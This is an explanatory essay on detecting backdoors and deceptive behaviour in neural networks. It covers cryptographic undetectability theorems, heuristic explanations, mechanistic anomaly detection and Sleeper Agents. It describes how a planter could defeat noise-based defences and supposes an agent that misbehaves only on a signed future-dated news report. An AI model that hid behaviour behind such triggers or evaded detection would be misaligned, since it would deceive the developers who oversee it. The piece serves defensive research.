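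A defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for planted backdoors has a similar problem. It adds random noise to each input and combines the network's answers, which can disrupt a small planted change. But the defender needs to know how large the change might be, and a planter who knows the noise can prepare for it. A date used as a trigger is harder to disrupt, because rewording a prompt that describes events from 2028 leaves the date just as clear.

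### Where would a secret key come from?

A signature backdoor needs someone who holds the signing key, and ordinary training involves no such person. If ordinary training produced a model that misbehaved only on inputs signed with a key nobody had, the model would never misbehave in practice. A deceptive model needs a trigger that occurs naturally in use, and testers can often imitate such a trigger.

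There may be exceptions, because other people already have signing keys. For example, an AI agent with internet access might misbehave only after it finds a news report from 2028 with the publisher's valid digital signature. Testers in 2026 could not forge the report, but the agent could check a real one with ordinary software. Training would not need to create a key or put a signature check into the weights.

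An exact verifier could handle this hypothetical agent better than it handles a signature backdoor. The agent's signature check runs outside the network, so the analyst can let it return either "valid" or "invalid" without producing a signature. The verifier can then examine what the agent does after a "valid" result.

ARC does not expect ordinary training to produce cryptographic obfuscation. But trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so ARC treats a looser kind of obfuscation as a possible problem and suggests using information about how the model was trained to address it. In the obfuscation theorem, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the original function from the backdoored one. A developer who can observe the whole training process might have a similar advantage, which a customer who receives only the finished weights would lack.

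Experiments with planted backdoors can't show how often deception arises when nobody plants it. One *Sleeper Agents* author argues that the paper's models are a closer analogy to naturally arising deception than most backdoored networks are, because their reasoning is consistent with deceptive alignment. A commenter on the paper finds it easy to argue that attackers could poison training data, but harder to argue that such behaviour would arise naturally.

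### Heuristic explanations

ARC has proposed replacing proofs with heuristic explanations, which describe why a network behaves as it does and support an estimate of its behaviour, but not a guarantee. A proof, such as the short ones by Gross and colleagues, has to allow for the worst case in the parts it leaves unexplained. A heuristic explanation treats those parts as unrelated unless someone finds a connection.

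Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case they remove 10 points, so we can't prove that the answer is safe. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is usually around 1 point in either direction, and the chance that it removes 5 points is less than one in a million. The heuristic estimate is therefore that the answer is almost certainly safe.

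Someone planting a backdoor can choose weights that make such terms add up along a secret direction. The assumption then fails exactly where the trigger acts, and the estimate stays wrong until someone finds the direction. The hidden-weight backdoors rely on that direction being infeasible to find. Heuristic explanations look more promising for networks that nobody has tampered with, although ordinary training also creates connections between the parts.

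In a related approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, a developer checks one input at a time. The developer first explains why the model gives good answers on trusted inputs, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for its answer to a new input. If a model starts writing insecure code after a certain date, the date affects the answer in a way the explanation does not include, so the developer could reject the answer. The decision-tree defence by Christiano and colleagues is a simple example of checking how a model reaches its answer. ARC lists whether such defences exist for other kinds of model among its main open questions.

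### Two readings of the undetectability theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. Their strongest support is their Fourier-feature and ReLU constructions, which a customer can't tell from honest models even with access to all the weights. Customers therefore have reason to suspect honest suppliers too.

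The theorems leave open some ways of verifying an untrusted model. Those that apply even when the tester has the weights cover only particular kinds of network, and they assume that the supplier gives the tester no proof. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier prove it trained the model correctly, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. They note that this works when the customer needs only computing power. If the supplier also provides the expertise, the customer may have no agreed training procedure to check against.

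On a narrower reading, the theorems concern only suppliers who deliberately use cryptography. Kaneko's result supports this reading for attackers who control only the labels, since they can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. There is also no known reason why ordinary training would produce the specially chosen random weights that the constructions need. The theorems therefore give no evidence that deception arising in training would be undetectable.

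Concealed behaviour may still be hard to find. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can find every backdoor in every network, so any detector must assume something about how the network was made. A developer who trained the model and kept full records can test some of those assumptions. For a customer who has only the weights from an untrusted supplier, it is safer to assume that a backdoor could escape detection, because the supplier could have chosen the weights to defeat whatever test the customer runs.
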